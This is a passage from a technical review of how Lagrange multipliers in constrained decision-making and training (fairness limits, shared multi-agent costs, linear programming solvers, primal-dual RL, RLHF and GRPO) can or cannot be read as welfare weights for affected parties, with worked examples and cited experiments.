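They tested this on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The parity limit stopped binding once ε reached about 0.175. Tightening the limit from there generally gave women more positive decisions and men fewer, but neither trend was steady, and over some ranges both groups lost. They suggest that someone who cares more about welfare than parity might prefer an ε of about 0.045 to the stricter 0.015.

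The experiment covers one dataset, one type of classifier and a substitute for the real gap, so it cannot show how often stricter parity harms both groups in practice. The welfare measure also assumes that a positive decision is always good for the person, which may be false for someone who receives a loan and cannot repay it. More fundamentally, Hu and Chen acknowledge that people sometimes object to the gap itself, and closing it may matter more than how much the worse-off group has. In those cases, a negative weight on the better-off group is part of the rule's purpose.

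In the preprint, Hu and Chen (2019) also argued that any set of classifications maximises welfare for some positive weights on individuals. This is compatible with the finding that some classifications leave both groups worse off than they could be, because their imagined planner has a fixed number of positive decisions to hand out and cannot give out more. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula also sets the weights so that a positive decision adds the same amount to weighted welfare whoever receives it. Every way of distributing the same number of positive decisions then ties for best, so the weights do not explain why the classifier produced one distribution rather than another.

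### Dividing a shared limit

So far, a single decision-maker has chosen the policy, and the objective has determined who bears the burden of the constraint. The answer is less settled when each party controls its own actions but all of them share one limit, like households on a power line. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Bears the Burden?* that the multiplier then sets the size of the penalty but not how it is divided among the parties.

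In their method, each of N agents learns to maximise its own reward minus a penalty. For a shared cost c with multiplier λ, agent i's effective reward is

rᵢ − N λ ρᵢ c,

where the ρᵢ are responsibility shares that add up to 1. The multiplier responds only to the total cost. With equal shares of 1/N, every agent faces the usual penalty λc. Changing the shares leaves the limit and the original rewards as they were, and only changes which agents have more reason to adjust.

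Cao and colleagues show this separation exactly with a small game in their appendix. Suppose two agents want to use 6 and 4 units of a resource, and each loses half the square of its distance from its preferred amount. Together they may use only 8 units, so they must cut 2 in total. Agent i cuts its use by 2ρᵢ. With equal shares ρᵢ, each agent cuts 1 unit, while with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, they cut 1.5 and 0.5. The multiplier is 0.125 in both cases, so we cannot infer from it how much each agent cut.

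The best division depends on how much each agent's loss matters. If the first agent's welfare counts three times as much as the second's, the best shares are 1/4 and 3/4, which reduce the total weighted loss from 2 to 1.5. A single decision-maker who maximised the same weighted welfare would choose the same cuts.

Cao and colleagues prove a more general version for games with concave payoffs and convex costs, under some further conditions. Each list of shares leads to one equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour within the limits. When the shares change slightly, every binding cost stays at its limit, but total welfare generally changes. Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, so for learned policies the support for adjusting the shares comes from experiments.

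The method chooses the shares during training by making several copies of the agents, training each copy for a few more rounds and estimating how a change in the shares would affect total welfare. It then adjusts the shares, discards the copies and continues training the original agents. In four simulated tasks, the researchers compared this method with equal shares and with separate multipliers for each agent. The next table gives average total welfare (higher is better), in thousands for the buildings and in millions for the inventory.

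| Task | Agents | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | Learned shares | Shared cost with learned shares | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one grid | 3 | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Inventory | 400 | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
| Harvesting | 7 | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 36.82 | 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 0.89 | 1 |

The inventory task has a second limit, which all three methods met. Separate multipliers made no difference to the buildings because the multipliers started equal and responded to the same total cost, so they stayed equal.

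Learned shares had the highest average welfare in every task, but the evidence that they divide a binding limit better is weaker than this suggests. In the inventory task, costs were still over their limit. In the harvesting task, the cost was far below its limit, so in theory the multiplier should be zero and its division should not matter. Results also varied widely across the six training runs for driving and the three for each of the other tasks. In the driving task, the standard deviation with learned shares was about 20, larger than their average gain of 14.5 over equal shares.

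The buildings are the clearest case, but the result was sensitive to the settings. Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings on the same three training seeds. Three of the settings gave lower average welfare than equal shares, and all six exceeded the limit on average.

In one matched pair of runs, the method gave the three buildings 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218 of the penalty, and they used 37.6, 32.7 and 18.9 kWh less electricity than with equal shares. The first two had been too cold for much of the time, so using less cooling also made them more comfortable. Their comfort rewards rose by 4,430 and 480, while the third building's fell by 30, so the building with the largest share of the penalty gained the most. Perfect training would presumably have prevented the overcooling without a penalty, so at least part of this gain probably came from correcting a training mistake rather than dividing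 a sacrifice more fairly.

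## When is there no single set of weights to report?

Several sets of welfare weights can support the same policy, and the multipliers are only one of those sets. At some floors even the multipliers are not unique, because raising the floor slightly reduces the operator's objective by more per unit than lowering it slightly would increase it. If the decision-maker is not allowed to randomise, the multipliers may be unique but only loosely related to the policy it chooses.

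### Weights that the multipliers miss

In the four-action problem with floors of 4, 1 and 2, the multipliers are 0.5, 2 and 0. To find every set of weights that supports the same mix of A, B and C, keep the operator's weight at 1 and call party 3's weight t. The mix uses A, B and C, so these must have the same combined reward:

10 + 8t = 6 + 8w₁ = 2 + 4w₂ + 4t.

This gives w₁ = 0.5 + t and w₂ = 2 + t. D must not score higher than the other three, so 7 + 14t ≤ 10 + 8t, which means t is at most 0.5. The mix is therefore optimal for the weights (1, 0.5 + t, 2 + t, t) for every t from 0 to 0.5.

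The multipliers correspond to t = 0 only because party 3 gets 3, which is above its floor of 2. A slack floor always has a multiplier of zero, however much the decision-maker values that party. Suppose the operator cared about party 3 and maximised V₀ + 0.3V₃ under the same floors. The effective weights would be 1, 0.8, 2.3 and 0.3. With these weights, A, B and C would each score 12.4 and D would score 11.2. The best mix would be the same as before, and party 3's multiplier would still be zero.

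The zero does show that party 3's guarantee makes no difference to the policy. Zadorojniy and Shwartz note that an optimal policy remains optimal when the slack constraints are removed.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from the available actions, because a decision-maker who weighted party 3 above 0.5 would start using D, which can give party 3 another unit while taking 0.5 from the operator and nothing from parties 1 and 2. The lower limit of 0 comes only from the convention that weights are not negative. At weights of 1, 0.25, 1.75 and −0.25, A, B and C each score 8 and D scores 3.5, so a decision-maker who wanted to harm party 3 could choose the same mix. No policy that gives parties 1 and 2 exactly 4 and 1 leaves party 3 with less than 3.

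The uncertainty about party 3 also affects comparisons between the others. Party 2's weight is 4 times party 1's when t is 0, but only 2.5 times when t is 0.5.

With the operator's weight fixed, there are three weights to find, but a tie between three actions provides only two equations, so one weight is left free. A policy typically has one randomisation for each binding floor, so each slack floor leaves one weight free within some range.

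Different sets of weights can be consistent with the current policy but rank a new option differently. Suppose a new action, F, gives the operator a payoff of 8, party 3 a payoff of 14 and the others nothing. At t = 0, F scores 8 against 10 for A, B and C, so the operator would ignore it. At t = 0.5, F scores 15 against 14, so a decision-maker with those weights would switch to it.

### Floors at a kink

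If party 1's floor rises to 5, party 3 gets exactly its minimum of 2. The dual objective for the weights above is then

(10 + 8t) − 5(0.5 + t) − (2 + t) − 2t = 5.5,

whatever the value of t. Every point on the segment from (0.5, 2, 0) to (1, 2.5, 0.5) is now an optimal list of multipliers.

Each end of the segment is the correct rate for one direction of change in the floor. Lowering party 1's floor from 5 to 4.9 gives the operator 5.55, a gain of 0.5 per unit. Raising it to 5.1 leaves the operator with 5.4, a loss of 1 per unit. The rates differ because the graph of V\* bends at 5, where it has two one-sided derivatives. An analyst who compared only the results for 4.9 and 5.1 would find an average rate of 0.75, which is also a valid multiplier but not the rate for a change in either direction.

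Economists use the envelope theorem to find such slopes. It states that the derivative of the best achievable value with respect to a parameter equals the parameter's direct effect on the Lagrangian, with the solution and the multipliers held fixed. The usual version assumes that the derivative exists. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, prove a version for each direction separately. For a floor, their formulas reduce to a simple rule:

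- raising party i's floor costs the operator the largest optimal λᵢ per unit, and
- lowering it gains the operator the smallest optimal λᵢ per unit.

If the multiplier is unique, the two rates are equal and V\* has a derivative. The theorem requires that, for each floor, some policy exceeds that floor while meeting the others. This condition fails when party 1's floor reaches 6, the highest achievable level. Lowering the floor from there raises V\* by 1 per unit, but party 1's multiplier has no upper limit because no policy can meet a higher floor.

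Marimon and Werner's result also covers changes to several floors at once. If each party i's floor changes at rate uᵢ, the operator's loss per unit of change is the largest value of λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ over all optimal multipliers. Suppose party 1's floor rises from 5 to 5.1 and party 3's falls from 2 to 1.9. Every point on the segment gives the exact loss, 0.05. Calculating the effect of each change separately and adding the results would give a loss of 0.1 from party 1's floor and no saving from party 3's, double the true loss. Separate ranges for each party are therefore less informative than the segment.

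In one of their examples, many solutions share a single multiplier. A planner divides a fixed amount of a good between two people whose welfare equals what they receive. If both have a weight of 1/2, every division that uses up the good is optimal, and an additional unit is worth 1/2 in every case. At party 1's floor of 5, by contrast, the one optimal mix has more than one set of multipliers.

Floors picked at random would almost never fall exactly on a kink, but a designer's promise that nobody will be worse off than at present can put them there. Suppose the mix for floors of 4, 1 and 2 is already in use, and the designer replaces these floors with what the parties now receive, 4, 1 and 3. The policy does not change, but party 3's multiplier can now be anything from 0 to 0.5, because every set of weights that supports the policy is now a valid set of multipliers.

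A floor close to a kink causes similar trouble in practice. With a floor of 4.99 for party 1, the only optimal multiplier for that party is 0.5, and the dual objective is 5.505. A list that gives party 1 a multiplier of 1 has a dual objective of 5.51. A solver that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could return either.

### What a solver returns

When more than one list of multipliers is optimal, the list a solver reports depends on its algorithm. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at whichever end of the segment of optimal lists its route leads to. Interior-point methods approach the solution from inside the feasible region and end up strictly between the ends. With either method, the output usually shows one list and doesn't indicate that others are also optimal.

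*Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives an example of minimising cost subject to three minimum requirements. LINDO, a commercial package, reported prices of 0, 10 and 13.5 for them, but prices of 18, 10 and 0 are equally optimal. Raising the first requirement by 0.1 adds 1.8 to the cost, although LINDO's price for it was zero. Lowering either the first or the third requirement alone saves nothing, because each forces the same amount of the same activity. If the first and third requirements were guarantees to two different parties, one solver could report that the first guarantee was free and another that the third was, although the cost comes from both together.

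Solvers also report the range over which each price holds, and these ranges can be wrong too. Berkelaar, Roos and Terlaky (1996), in *The Optimal Set and Optimal Partition Approach to Linear and Quadratic Programming*, ran a small transportation problem through five commercial packages. For a customer who needed 3 units, the packages gave ranges of 2–7, 2–4, 2–5, 2–3 and 2–7, while the correct range was 0–7. Each package reported how far its own "basis", the set of variables it used to compute the solution, remained optimal, and the ranges differed because several bases can produce the same solution.

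These tests are decades old, but faster software does not remove the problem, because its cause is mathematical. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Jansen, de Jong and colleagues, 1997) reviewed the problem and tested three methods of complete analysis on a large oil refinery model. Koltai and Tatay likewise warn that most linear programming software gives misleading information in such cases, and discuss how this could affect managers' decisions.

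Some learning algorithms make the multipliers unique by penalising large ones. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of ω/2 times the sum of the squared multipliers, which makes each multiplier equal to its constraint's violation divided by ω. In the four-action problem with party 1's floor at 5 and ω = 0.01, the multipliers are 0.5, 2 and 0, the end of the segment nearest to zero. Parties 1 and 2 fall short of their floors by 0.005 and 0.02. Using these multipliers to estimate the loss in the objective from raising each floor would underestimate that loss for all three parties.

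An arbitrary choice of multipliers can do more harm when a solver works through a problem one period at a time. Marimon and Werner show that choosing among several multipliers separately in each period can produce inconsistent lists, even though the policy remains optimal. If the guarantees concern what each party will receive in future, an inconsistent choice can break them. Suppose a planner divides 10 units per period between two people, the discount factor is 0.9, and the second person must always be able to expect an average of at least 4. The planner can give that person nothing this period and promise an average of 4.44 from the next period on. If the planner keeps track of only the welfare weights, which are equal by then, it can do the same in every later period, and the second person may never receive anything. Marimon and Werner prevent this by carrying the promise forward along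 with the weights.

### Reporting a range

Solving two more linear programs for each party gives the range of its multiplier. Both keep the dual program's constraints and add the condition that the dual objective equals V\*. One minimises λᵢ and the other maximises it. In the four-action problem with party 1's floor at 5, the added condition is w − 5λ₁ − λ₂ − 2λ₃ = 5.5, and the results are as follows.

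| Party | Floor | Operator's gain per unit if the floor falls | Operator's loss per unit if the floor rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

These programs are small here, but in a problem with many states they are about as large as the dual program. Ho considered the method too cumbersome for conventional software and derived smaller programs from the solver's internal tables. Often neither method is necessary. If the solver's reported range allows any increase in a floor, the reported multiplier is correct for an increase, and the same is true for decreases. Further work is needed only when the range allows no change in one direction.

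Not every combination of weights within the table's ranges supports the policy. For example, weights of 0.5, 2.5 and 0 give C a score of 12, against 10 for A and B. A complete report would therefore also give the two ends of the segment, (0.5, 2, 0) and (1, 2.5, 0.5). Any weighted average of the two is also valid.

To find all the weights that support a policy, including those that the multipliers miss, an analyst can use the same method without the floors. Under these weights, every action the policy uses must be at least as good as any other action in its state. With the original floors of 4, 1 and 2, this gives ranges of 0.5–1, 2–2.5 and 0–0.5, even though the multipliers are unique. The multipliers measure how the optimal value changes when the guarantees change, while the wider ranges show which preferences could explain the policy.

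### When the policy cannot randomise

Everything so far assumes that the decision-maker can mix actions. If it must pick a single action under the original floors, it has to choose D, although the multipliers stay at 0.5, 2 and 0. D has the lowest score of the four actions at those weights, so the multipliers do not explain the choice.

They also misstate how much the operator loses when the designer raises a floor. Raising party 1's floor from 1 to 4 loses the operator nothing, because D is the only option that meets the guarantees throughout that range. Above 4, no option meets them. The next table shows what happens if the designer drops whole guarantees instead.

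| Guarantees dropped | Best single action | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | D | 1 |
| Party 1's | C | 2 |
| Party 2's | D | 1 |
| Party 3's | D | 1 |
| Parties 1 and 2's | A | 10 |
| Parties 1 and 3's | C | 2 |
| Parties 2 and 3's | B | 6 |

Party 2 has the largest multiplier, but dropping its guarantee alone gains nothing. Party 3's multiplier is zero, yet dropping its guarantee along with party 2's raises the operator's value from 1 to 6. With so few options, it is better to report a table like this than any list of weights.

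Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 1 make D the best action, with a score of 23 against 22 for B and 18 each for A and C, but they would misrepresent the operator's motives. Any weights that favour D must give party 3 at least 0.5, the operator's loss per unit that party 3 gains from D, even though party 3 gets four times its floor. These weights also lead to the wrong prediction if party 1 loses its guarantee. The operator would switch to C, but a decision-maker with these weights would stay with D.

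*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that the loss from avoiding randomisation can be as large as the whole difference in value between the best and worst policies. The loss is nearly that large in its two-state example when the process starts on the left with probability 0.51. Always moving right leaves the second party 0.02 below its floor. A policy that stays left 4% of the time corrects this and gives the operator 0.98. The only deterministic policy that meets the floor is never to move, which gives the operator 0.49, the lowest value possible.

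Accountability is one reason to accept such a loss, as in Szepesvári's website example. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can make a random decision reproducible, but the person affected still has no explanation of why the draw went against them. Montenegro and colleagues cite reliability, safety and traceability, and McMahan adds that deterministic policies are easy to implement and help several agents coordinate. In the four-action problem, party 2 gets nothing in three steps out of four under the mix, but gets 2 at every step under D.

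The other parties may also prefer the deterministic policy. Moving from the mix to D loses the operator 5, but party 3 gains 5 and party 2 gains 1. The accountability argument is strongest for one-time decisions, because a party that loses the draw then gets nothing. For repeated decisions, the rotation A, B, C, B avoids the draws without lowering the averages.

Each decision is easier to explain under a deterministic policy, but it is harder to show that the policy as a whole is the best available. With randomisation, a sceptical party can confirm that a policy is optimal by checking that the operator's value equals the dual bound. For D, the value is 1 and the bound is 6, which does not show whether a better deterministic policy exists. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Eugene Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy is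 NP-hard, using the same link to round tours as Szepesvári's map of towns. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Allowing small violations makes the problem easier. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm for several constraints that finds a deterministic policy at least as good for the operator as the best one that meets every constraint, while violating each constraint by at most a chosen ε. In terms of floors, the algorithm gives each party a running target. At every step, it chooses an action and a new target for each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the expected new target meets the current one. Choosing these targets exactly is NP-hard, so the algorithm rounds them and considers the next states one at a time.

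The running time is polynomial only if the number of constraints is fixed. Each additional party multiplies it by a factor that grows with the number of states and time steps, so the method suits a few groups better than thousands of individuals. McMahan's policies can also depend on everything that has happened so far, which lets them rotate between actions. They can't rotate if a rule has to treat the same state the same way every time.

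When actions vary continuously, Montenegro and colleagues train a policy with random noise and then switch the noise off. They prove that this converges to the best deterministic policy under assumptions that include one ruling out getting stuck at a poor solution. By their account, the guarantee for an earlier method that learns a deterministic policy directly requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error would take about 262,000 times as many samples. Their approach suits a steering angle, where the noise varies around a central value that the car can use on its own, but the mix of A, B and C has no such centre.

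## Can the multipliers of a trained model be read as weights?

The multipliers of a trained model are welfare weights only if training has converged and the multipliers apply to the parties' actual rewards, not rescaled ones. Linear programming software finds the policy and the multipliers together, and both are provably optimal if the primal and dual objective values match. Neural network training adjusts both step by step, often rescales the rewards, and usually stops when a budget runs out, which may be before it converges.

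### How training sets the multipliers

The usual method, primal-dual training, alternates between two steps. In the version that Paternain and colleagues analyse, each round goes as follows:

1. Train the policy on the merged reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Measure each party's value Vᵢ and change its multiplier to max(0, λᵢ + η(bᵢ − Vᵢ)), where η is the step size.

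Training the policy to completion in every round is expensive, so most practical programs improve it only a little before updating the multipliers.

The second step adds η times the party's current shortfall to its multiplier. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all shortfalls so far, with surpluses counted as negative. Partway through training, the multiplier may therefore be far from its optimal value.

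Suppose training on the four-action problem starts with all multipliers at zero, η is 0.1, and the policy is always an exact best response. The policy chooses A in the first two rounds, which leaves party 1 short by 4 and party 2 short by 1 in each round. The multipliers are then 0.8 for party 1 and 0.2 for party 2, a ratio of 4 to 1, while the ratio at the optimum is 1 to 4. Party 1's multiplier is larger early on only because its floor is higher. The policy then alternates between B and A. Each round of B leaves party 3 short by 2 and raises its multiplier to 0.2, which adds 1.6 to A's score in the next round but only 0.8 to C's. Party 2 therefore gets nothing until round 24, when its multiplier has reached 2.3 and C scores more than A, 12 against 11.6.

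### Why the last policy may not settle

The running total also explains why averages over many rounds behave well. Replacing a negative multiplier with zero can only raise it, so after K rounds

average shortfall ≤ (final multiplier − initial multiplier) / (ηK).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks towards zero as K grows, so the average policy comes closer to meeting the floor no matter how much the individual policies swing.

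The individual policies can keep oscillating because the policy update and the multiplier update each respond to conditions that the other is about to change. While a party is below its floor, its multiplier rises. The multiplier is therefore highest when the party reaches the floor, so the policy overshoots. The multiplier then falls until the party drops below the floor again.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple type of game. In its smallest version, one player changes x to increase the product xy, and the other changes y to reduce it. The only balanced point is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time, x becomes x + αy and y becomes y − αx. Each step multiplies their distance from the balanced point by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards.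 With α = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps.

Averaging hides these swings, but developers normally deploy the last policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues changed the updates in two ways so that the last policy itself converges.

Their first method gives the policy a bonus for randomness and penalises large multipliers, both in proportion to a parameter τ. The modified problem has a single balanced point, and the policy and multipliers converge to it. The number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many rounds. Like Montenegro and colleagues' penalty on large multipliers, the modification leaves any party with a positive multiplier slightly below its floor, unless the designer trains with a slightly higher floor.

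Their second method, called optimistic, first predicts the next policy and multipliers, then goes back and takes the real step using the gradients at the predicted point. A simple variant replaces the current gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which assumes that the next change in the gradient will resemble the last. In the game with x and y, this variant reduces the distance from the balanced point by about 40% in 100 steps. Ding and colleagues prove that the error of their optimistic method shrinks by a constant factor per round if the step size is small enough, every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, and all optimal policies visit the states at the same rates. The factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1, which makes progress slow.

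In a simulation, Ding and colleagues compared four methods with the same step size. The ordinary method kept oscillating, and its final policy broke the constraint. The optimistic method barely oscillated and earned the highest reward, and the regularised method earned slightly less. The fourth, an earlier method designed to damp oscillations, was also stable but earned far less.

### How a penalty removes the ties

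Even exact multipliers usually leave several policies tied for best, so treating them as a complete specification is a mistake. However, the standard objective for training language models includes a term that breaks the ties.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

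KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all responses y to a prompt x.

The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action that does not affect later prompts.

Suppose the objective is a weighted sum Σ wₖRₖ of some rewards, and other rewards Rⱼ have floors. For fixed multipliers, the merged reward is S = Σ wₖRₖ + Σ λⱼRⱼ. The best response to it is

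π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( S(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for S and substitute the result into the penalised reward for one prompt:

Σ π(y | x) [ S(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only best response. By strong duality, the constrained optimum is a best response to the optimal multipliers, so it must be π\*. Anyone who knows the rewards, the weights wₖ, the reference model and β can therefore work out the policy from the multipliers, without knowing the floors.

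In an example from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between two responses. The first earns 1 for the objective and −0.7 for safety, while the second earns 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least zero, so the model can choose the first response at most 30% of the time. The optimal multiplier on safety is 1, which gives both responses a merged reward of 0.3. Every mix of the two would therefore be optimal, unless there is also a penalty for departing from a reference model. If the reference model chooses the first response 30% of the time, matching it is then the only optimum.

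*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the formula to reduce the problem of being helpful within a limit on harm to a one-dimensional search for λ.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) applies the same idea to a welfare floor. It maximises a target population's reward while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum average reward, and the group's multiplier is the only unknown in the dual problem.

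The next table shows the effect of the penalty in the four-action problem, with a reference policy that chooses each action a quarter of the time. The last two rows give the values of parties 1 and 2 if party 1's weight is 0.01 above its optimal multiplier.

| | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1's multiplier | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Party 2's multiplier | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
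| Party 1's value after the error (floor 4) | 8 | 5.52 | 4.16 |
| Party 2's value after the error (floor 1) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

A stronger penalty makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the weights, but it also changes what the multipliers measure. They become shadow prices of the operator's reward minus the penalty. At β = 1, party 1's multiplier is 0.58. About 0.51 of that comes from the operator's loss of reward, and the rest comes from the increase in the penalty as the policy moves further from the reference policy.

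The reference model also influences the trained model in a way the multipliers don't measure. If the reference model makes one response twice as likely as another, the effect is the same as adding β log 2 to the likelier response's merged reward. A party whose interests the reference model already serves may therefore have a multiplier of zero.

### Convergence in language models

Nobody can apply the formula for π\* exactly to a large language model, because there are too many possible responses to sum over. Developers instead train a network to approximate π\*, and oscillation becomes a problem again. In the example with two responses, ordinary primal-dual training with a step size of 0.6 failed to converge despite the penalty, while the optimistic method converged.

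Li and colleagues prove that, if the method can set every response's probability exactly, the errors in both the last policy and its multipliers shrink by a constant factor each round. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each policy update. The optimum in this case is the best policy the network can represent, which may differ from the best policy overall.

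The experiment tested the method on a version of Alpaca-7B, using about 27,000 training prompts and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Only safety had a floor. The step sizes were deliberately large enough to destabilise ordinary training. The optimistic version met the safety requirement with competitive rewards, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored higher on both helpfulness and safety.

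This is evidence that the method tolerates badly chosen step sizes better than ordinary training does, but carefully tuned ordinary training might do as well. The scores came from the same reward models that guided the training. The main comparisons cover rewards and safety, so they do not show how close the multiplier came to its optimal value. An experiment with a single floor also cannot test whether several parties' multipliers settle in the right proportions.

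### What normalisation does to the weights

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models, the model makes several attempts at each task. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely.

The order of operations matters when there are several rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that merging the rewards first and then normalising the total gives an advantage of

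Σ (λⱼσⱼ / σ_S) Zⱼ.

Here Zⱼ is reward j normalised separately, σⱼ is the standard deviation of reward j within the group, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the merged reward. The effective weight on Zⱼ therefore depends on how much the rewards vary, as well as on λⱼ.

Suppose every attempt in a group misses the goal and the attempts differ only in how often they enter lava. Then σ_S equals λσ for the lava penalty, so the penalty's effective weight is 1 whatever λ is. This helps explain why, in the gridworld experiment described earlier, a weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum.

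Normalising a merged reward causes particular trouble near the optimum. In the four-action problem, a group of four attempts might be A, B, B and C. With the right multipliers, each has a merged reward of 10, so the standard deviation is zero and the advantages are undefined. If party 1's multiplier is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the two Bs score 10.08, and normalising gives advantages of −1, 1, 1 and −1. A multiplier of 0.6 gives the same advantages, so a tiny imbalance produces as strong a training signal as a large one.

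The paper's remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then merge the resulting advantages, using the multipliers as weights. The researchers compared this with merging the rewards on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent had to avoid lava, which covered a fifth of the tiles, and keep its battery charged. Each constraint allowed violations 1% of the time, and training ran for 512,000 episodes with five random seeds. With merged rewards, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With merged advantages, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and the agent learned more stably and reached the goal more often.

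In a driving benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction, each 99% of the time. With merged rewards, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the target. The car's progress along the route kept increasing, even though it had almost no weight by then. Training with merged advantages responded much faster to the multipliers. On difficult test scenes, compliance with the drivable area was 92.8% with merged advantages and 88.7% with merged rewards, both below the target.

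Merged advantages make training follow the multipliers more closely, but those multipliers apply to normalised rewards. Dividing a party's reward by its standard deviation changes the reward's unit. The next table shows the conversion for the group A, B, B, C.

| | Operator | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of rewards in the group | 2.83 | 4 | 1.73 |
| Multiplier that balances the advantages | 1 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
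| Weight per unit of original reward | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The last row is each party's multiplier times the operator's standard deviation, divided by the party's own standard deviation. Without this conversion, party 2 would seem to have 1.7 times party 1's weight instead of 4 times. If the standard deviations vary between prompts, the conversion does too, and no single set of weights describes the whole run. The paper's multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1, so the multipliers must also be divided by that weight to put them on a scale where the operator's weight is 1.

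### Weights hidden in a judge's score

Weights can also enter through the reward. When several people have to share one response, such as a travel plan, developers often use another language model to score it. This model has to estimate how satisfied each person would be and set a weight for each person. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that these weights change from one evaluation to the next.

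Researchers wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people, and made 55 versions of each that changed only the presentation. In one case, reordering a plan's discussion of three travellers raised the score given by one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, from 3.5 to 5.5.

To isolate the effect of the weights, they had this judge report a weight wᵢ and a satisfaction score uᵢ for each person. If w̄ᵢ is the person's average weight across all versions of the plan, the shift due to changing weights is

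Σ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ) uᵢ.

The following table compares these shifts with the standard deviation of the scores for different versions of the same plan.

| People | Average shift | 95th percentile | Range from lowest to highest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 61.4% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% | 81.2% |

The weights varied by only about 5% to 11%. Because they add up to 1, changing them doesn't affect the weighted total when everyone is equally satisfied, but it has a larger effect when satisfaction differs widely. For example, if two people's satisfaction scores are 9 and 3, moving 0.05 of the weight from the second person to the first raises the total by 0.3.

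Changing weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance in scores, so most of the inconsistency had other causes. The shifts are still large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar plans, which matters in GRPO because it trains on comparisons within a group. They also make the multipliers harder to read as weights. If the judge's score is the objective and a person also has a floor, that person's effective weight is wᵢ + λᵢ, so publishing λᵢ alone would leave out wᵢ, which keeps changing.

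The proposed remedy, DecompR, fixes the weights for each request before the judge sees any plan. People whose requirements are harder to satisfy get more weight. The judge then scores each person's satisfaction separately, using tools to check facts such as prices. In an invented example, the traveller with the most requirements is only 40% satisfied, and the other two are at 95% and 80%. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. DecompR gives the first traveller a weight of 0.67, which lowers the score to 0.55.

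When the judge chose the weights each time, the variance between versions was 58% higher for eight people than for two. It was 18% higher with DecompR's weights and 20% higher with equal weights. The added stability therefore comes from fixing the weights in advance, so favouring people with difficult requirements needs a separate justification. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may not be the only correct ones.

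They also used the scores to train a model with 30 billion parameters. On 650 new travel tasks, average group utility was 7.07 with DecompR, 6.50 with a judge that gave one overall score, and 6.17 before this training. The fairness scores were 49.8, 46.4 and 48.1, respectively. The separate, tool-assisted satisfaction scores may account for part of these gains, since no training run combined them with equal weights. All the experiments concern travel planning.

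### Checks before publishing the multipliers

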